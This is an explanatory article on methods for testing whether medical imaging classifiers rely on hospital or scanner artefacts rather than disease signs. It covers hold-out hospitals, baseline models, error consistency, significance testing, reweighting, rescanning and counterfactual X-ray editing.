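The experimenter should hold out one whole hospital at a time, training the model on the others and testing it on the one left out. Cropping the images is not enough, because Dack and Dai's network still identified the source collection almost perfectly from only the lungs, heart and main blood vessels.

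The AUC should be calculated within each hospital and then averaged, because pooling the patients can inflate the score of a model that recognises only the hospital. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of patients from two hospitals, and 80 per cent of the patients at one have the disease but only 20 per cent at the other. Such a model gets an AUC of 0.80 on the pooled patients and 0.50 within each hospital.

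Holding out hospitals doesn't remove a habit they share, such as using portable machines for the sickest patients.

### Comparison models

A few simple models show how much of the 0.70 a cheap cue could explain:

| Comparison model | What it receives | What a score near 0.70 would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness | One number per X-ray | Exposure or the overall density of the chest could be enough |
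| Intensity histogram | The share of pixels at each grey level | The mix of greys could be enough, without any layout |
| Acquisition metadata | Machine, view, settings and department, but no image | The way staff took the X-rays could be enough |
| Shuffled labels | The usual images with randomly reassigned labels | Leakage or a faulty evaluation |

The histogram should come from both the 8 by 8 image and the full-size one, because the full-size histogram also reflects fine grain that shrinking removes. This baseline is worth running because Burns and colleagues predicted race from grey values alone.

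If labels are shuffled so that each patient gets one random label for all their images, a network that recognises patients from training will score above 0.5. Giving every image its own random label can't detect this leakage, because recognising a patient then doesn't help the network. Shuffling patients' labels only within each hospital shows how much a network can gain by recognising the hospital.

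Metadata alone can predict a label better than the image does. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays, of which 3 per cent showed a fracture. An image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given only hospital data, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, reached 0.89. Adding the image to the hospital data didn't improve the score.

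This shows that the hospital's practices were informative enough for the image model to have used them, but it doesn't prove that the model did. Networks could also detect these practices from the pixels, identifying the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and priority orders with an AUC of 0.79.

Experimenters can also run narrower controls. Adding faint noise after shrinking the images tests how strong the cue is, covering the lungs tests whether the cue lies outside them, and planting an artefact of known strength tests whether the procedure can detect one. For a vision-language model, experimenters should also pair each question with another patient's X-ray.

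### Whether the two networks make the same errors

If the full-size and 8 by 8 networks use the same cue, they should tend to fail on the same patients. Error consistency (κ) measures this agreement beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that for two equally accurate classifiers, κ equals the probability that one copies the other's answer, if it otherwise answers independently.

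Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. With normally distributed scores and equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, AUCs of 0.90 and 0.70 correspond to accuracies of about 82 and 64 per cent. If the networks' errors were independent, their agreement would be 0.82 × 0.64 + 0.18 × 0.36 = 0.59. The highest possible agreement is 0.82, because the networks must differ on at least 18 per cent of the patients. So κ can't exceed (0.82 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) = 0.56, even if the full-size network correctly classifies every patient that the 8 by 8 network does.

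Klein and colleagues get a confidence interval for κ by resampling the images with replacement many times, recalculating κ each time and taking the middle 95 per cent of the values. With 400 images and a true κ of 0.5, the interval is still about 0.2 wide. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) also uses simulation, because later work found an error in the original formula for the interval. When patients have several X-rays each, the experimenter should resample patients instead of images.

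Agreement between networks suggests that they share a cue, but it can also come from the test set. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) describes ImageNet pictures that every network in the study got right and others that none did. Mild scarring could likewise cause two networks to fail on the same images even if one relies on lines and the other on patches, because both features are faint.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose two networks each judge the true state of 90 per cent of patients correctly and make independent mistakes, but 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Both networks then seem to fail on most of the mislabelled patients, which raises κ from 0 to 0.39.

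Agreement between two full-size networks trained from different random starts shows how high κ can realistically get. Agreement between the 8 by 8 network and the metadata model shows whether the network fails where the machine's identity is misleading, for example on healthy patients X-rayed with the portable machine.

### How large a score has to be

If a model's scores are unrelated to the labels, every order of the patients is equally likely, and the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

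SE = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12·n₁·n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of diseased and healthy patients. The last column of the table applies when the experimenter has tried 20 filters.

| Patients per class | Standard error | Range of 95% of guessing scores | Score needed after trying 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.52 |

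With 50 patients per class, an AUC of 0.55 is less than one standard error above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and may be due to chance. With 500 per class it is 2.7 standard errors above, which is good evidence if the experimenter ran only one test. An experiment needs about 520 patients per class to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.55.

Testing many filters raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so a score must lie about three standard errors or more from 0.5 to be significant. An AUC of 0.55 with 500 patients per class is no longer significant after this correction.

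This correction is stricter than necessary when all the filters use the same patients, because their scores rise and fall together. The experimenter can instead shuffle the test labels thousands of times, record the highest AUC across all the filters each time, and check how often it exceeds the highest AUC obtained with the real labels.

The formula applies only when performance is at chance and the patients are independent. Ten X-rays of one patient provide much less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients. Comparing two models also requires a confidence interval for the difference between their scores on the same patients. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimates that in more than 86 per cent of classification papers at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2023, the claim that the best method beat the second best had over a 5 per cent chance of being false.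 *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports that some ways of calculating confidence intervals make them too narrow.

### Matching and reweighting

Baselines show that an artefact could explain a score. To find out whether it does, the experimenter has to remove the correlation between the artefact and the label.

Badgeley and colleagues did this by choosing X-rays without fractures that resembled the ones with fractures in other respects. They didn't retrain the network.

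| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital data | 0.52 |

They conclude that the network's predictions came mainly from the matched variables. The last test set had 207 X-rays with fractures and 204 without, and the 95 per cent interval for the network's result on it runs from 0.46 to 0.58. The network could therefore still have a small ability to detect fractures. The X-rays came from only 186 patients, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

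Matching can also make the task harder. Doctors presumably mark an order as a priority when a patient seems badly hurt, so patients with priority orders but no fracture may have other injuries that look like fractures. But matching doesn't always lower the score. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's hip fracture model, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on.

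Reweighting keeps all the patients. Suppose the portable machine took 70 per cent of the diseased patients' X-rays and 30 per cent of the healthy ones'. A model that recognises only the machine would have an AUC of 0.70, exactly the 8 by 8 network's score. The experimenter gives each X-ray the weight

w = P(machine)/P(machine | class)

Half of all the X-rays come from the portable machine, but 70% of diseased patients' X-rays do. A diseased patient's X-ray therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 if it came from the portable machine and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 if it came from the fixed one. After weighting, the type of machine no longer predicts the disease. If the score on the 8 by 8 images stays at 0.70, the type of machine doesn't explain it.

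With 500 patients per class, the weighted sample is about as precise as 420 unweighted patients per class, while matching would keep only 300. Neither method works if one of the machines imaged no patients from one class, and neither corrects for an unrecorded setting. Lotfinia and colleagues took a related approach and compared patient groups within one hospital, X-ray view and age band.

Reversing the link between a cue and the label is a more sensitive test than removing that link. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* describes networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs on data where the patient's sex correctly predicted the diagnosis in 95 per cent of cases.

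| Training data | AUC on the original test set | AUC with no link to sex | AUC with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link to sex | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalanced by repeating rare combinations | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The first network's score didn't change when the link was removed from the test data, and collapsed only when the link was reversed. An experimenter who only removed the link could have missed the shortcut.

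### The same patient on two machines

Imaging the same patient on two machines holds the disease and anatomy constant. If the 8 by 8 network's score is consistently higher on images from the portable machine, the network is responding to the machine. The staff should use their normal settings on each machine, or the experiment will miss differences caused by how people operate the machines.

Imaging the same sample on several devices is more common with tissue slides than with X-rays, because a second X-ray means more radiation. *SCORPION* (2025) includes 480 pieces of tissue in five versions each, made by scanning 48 slides on five scanners and aligning the images. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses 323 lung cancer specimens scanned on six devices.

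Some models pass such tests. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three models graded prostate cancer on slides from three scanners. Agreement between scanners averaged 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and most slides got the same grade every time. But a model that passes on one pair of scanners may not pass on another. *UWarp* (2025) reports that a breast cancer model's scores agreed better between some pairs of scanners than between others. Rescanning also can't reveal an artefact in the slide itself, such as one caused by a laboratory's staining.

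Patients sometimes have two scans in one session. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) uses data from 22 people who had chest CT scans at a low and an ultra-low dose. Both scans were on the same scanner, so they test the effect of the acquisition settings but not of the machine. Another option is to scan a phantom, which is an artificial body. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) covers 13 CT scanners. Phantom scans show how machines change an image, but a network trained on patients may respond to them unpredictably.

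A generative model can simulate images from a second machine. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's machines. They then compared the change in performance on real X-rays from another manufacturer's machines with the change on simulated ones. Across 18 classifiers, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93. When they used ordinary changes in blur, contrast, brightness or sharpness instead of the simulation, the best correlation was 0.30.

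Blurring an X-ray is thus a poor substitute for testing on a different machine. How much better the simulation is remains less certain, because Stammel and colleagues used only one strength of each ordinary change. Performance dropped on the new machine for some of the 18 classifiers and improved for the others, so a simulation could produce a high correlation just by getting the direction right. A rank-based measure was lower, at 0.49 for the simulation and 0.13 for the best ordinary change. On mammograms, the simulation underestimated some of the real drops in performance.

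### Editing the disease into an X-ray

The opposite experiment changes the disease and keeps everything else the same. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray. The tool adds noise to the X-ray, then removes the noise guided by a text prompt, such as one asking for a mass in the upper right lung.

A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 800 edited X-rays and considered 93 per cent realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99 per cent of cases. Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76 and 70 per cent.

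They then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and tested four existing models on them. Adding one finding also raised the models' predictions for others. In Ark+, for example, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Training a new model on a mix of real and edited X-rays improved its AUC by 3 to 19 per cent on internal tests, and by 1 to 11 per cent for five of six findings on external ones.

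Some of those raised predictions were correct, because the tool often added more than the prompt asked for. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92 per cent of the X-rays edited to show fluid in the lungs. For most other findings, the figure was 35 to 50 per cent. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which may have made the realism figure too high. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes people can't see.

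In the invented example, the experimenter would add scarring to healthy patients' X-rays, shrink the original and edited versions to 8 by 8 pixels, and compare the network's scores. As a control, the experimenter would also edit the X-rays to show a normal chest, to measure how much the editing itself changes the score. If adding scarring raised the score by more than that, it would suggest that the network responds to the disease.

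However, if the disease and the look the machine gives an X-ray went together in the tool's training data, the tool may change both, as with edits that change a patient's apparent race. Cooke and colleagues mention an earlier tool, RadEdit, that changes only the region a person has marked. The experimenter could also use such a tool to remove the scars from diseased patients' X-rays and see whether the score falls.

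### Locating a shortcut

Attribution maps can suggest where a suspected cue lies, but checking them one by one works poorly when people can't see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares the maps of three models across a whole test set. One is the model under test, one predicts the suspected characteristic, such as sex, and one predicts the disease after training on data balanced for that characteristic.

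OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each image and takes the median rank for each model. It then removes from the first two models' rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking predicts, and correlates the remainders:

ρ = corr(e_test, e_characteristic)

A high ρ means that the model under test departs from the balanced model by attending to the regions that reveal the characteristic.

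Achara and colleagues tried this on fluid around the lungs, with sex as the suspected shortcut. When only 50 of 10,000 training X-rays broke the link between the two, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions. As they raised the share of such X-rays to 40 per cent, ρ fell towards zero. But a simple classifier could recover sex from one network's features almost as well at 40 per cent (AUC 0.908) as with only 50 such X-rays (0.924). OSCAR therefore tracked the use of the shortcut better than a test of what the features encode did.

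The maps helped less with fixing the X-ray models. On photographs of faces, reducing the influence of the suspect regions raised one network's accuracy on its worst-performing group from 21 to 75 per cent. On X-rays, the same step raised it from 26 to 30 per cent for one network and lowered it from 35 to 33 per cent for another. Achara and colleagues think the cue for sex may be spread across the chest.

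OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, reliable attribution maps and a characteristic that somebody already suspects and has recorded. Its significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar importance, so the p-values may be too small. In the invented example, OSCAR could show whether the disease network relies on the same regions as a network that detects the portable machine, but it would help little if the cue were the brightness of the whole image.

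### What different patterns of results suggest

The table lists possible results for the invented example. We assume that the test set is large enough to distinguish each score from guessing, except in rows that give the number of patients.

| Pattern of results | Explanation it favours | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on shuffled labels beat chance | Leakage or a faulty evaluation | Whether any real cue exists as well |
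| AUC of 0.55 with 50 patients per class | None | Everything |
| The 8 by 8 network beats chance within its own hospitals but not at new ones | A cue specific to those hospitals | Whether the disease looks different in the new hospitals' patients |
| The metadata model equals the 8 by 8 network, whose score falls to chance after matching | An acquisition artefact | Whether matching left only unusually hard cases |
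| Mean brightness alone equals the 8 by 8 network | Overall brightness is enough | Whether exposure or diseased tissue causes the difference |
| The full-size network fails at 128 pixels, but retrained networks do well | Coarse information exists that the full-size network can't use alone | Whether it relied on the lines or the blurred images were unfamiliar |
| Both networks fail on the same patients | A shared cue | Whether mild disease or wrong labels cause the agreement |
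| The score holds after matching, but changes when the same patient moves to the other machine | A mixture of signal and artefact | How much each contributes |
| The score holds after matching and across machines, and rises when an edit adds the disease | A signal | Whether an unrecorded setting or a trace of the editing contributes |
| The score holds after matching and across machines, but doesn't change when an edit adds the disease | A cue that accompanies the disease, such as age or build | Whether the edit left out a real coarse sign |
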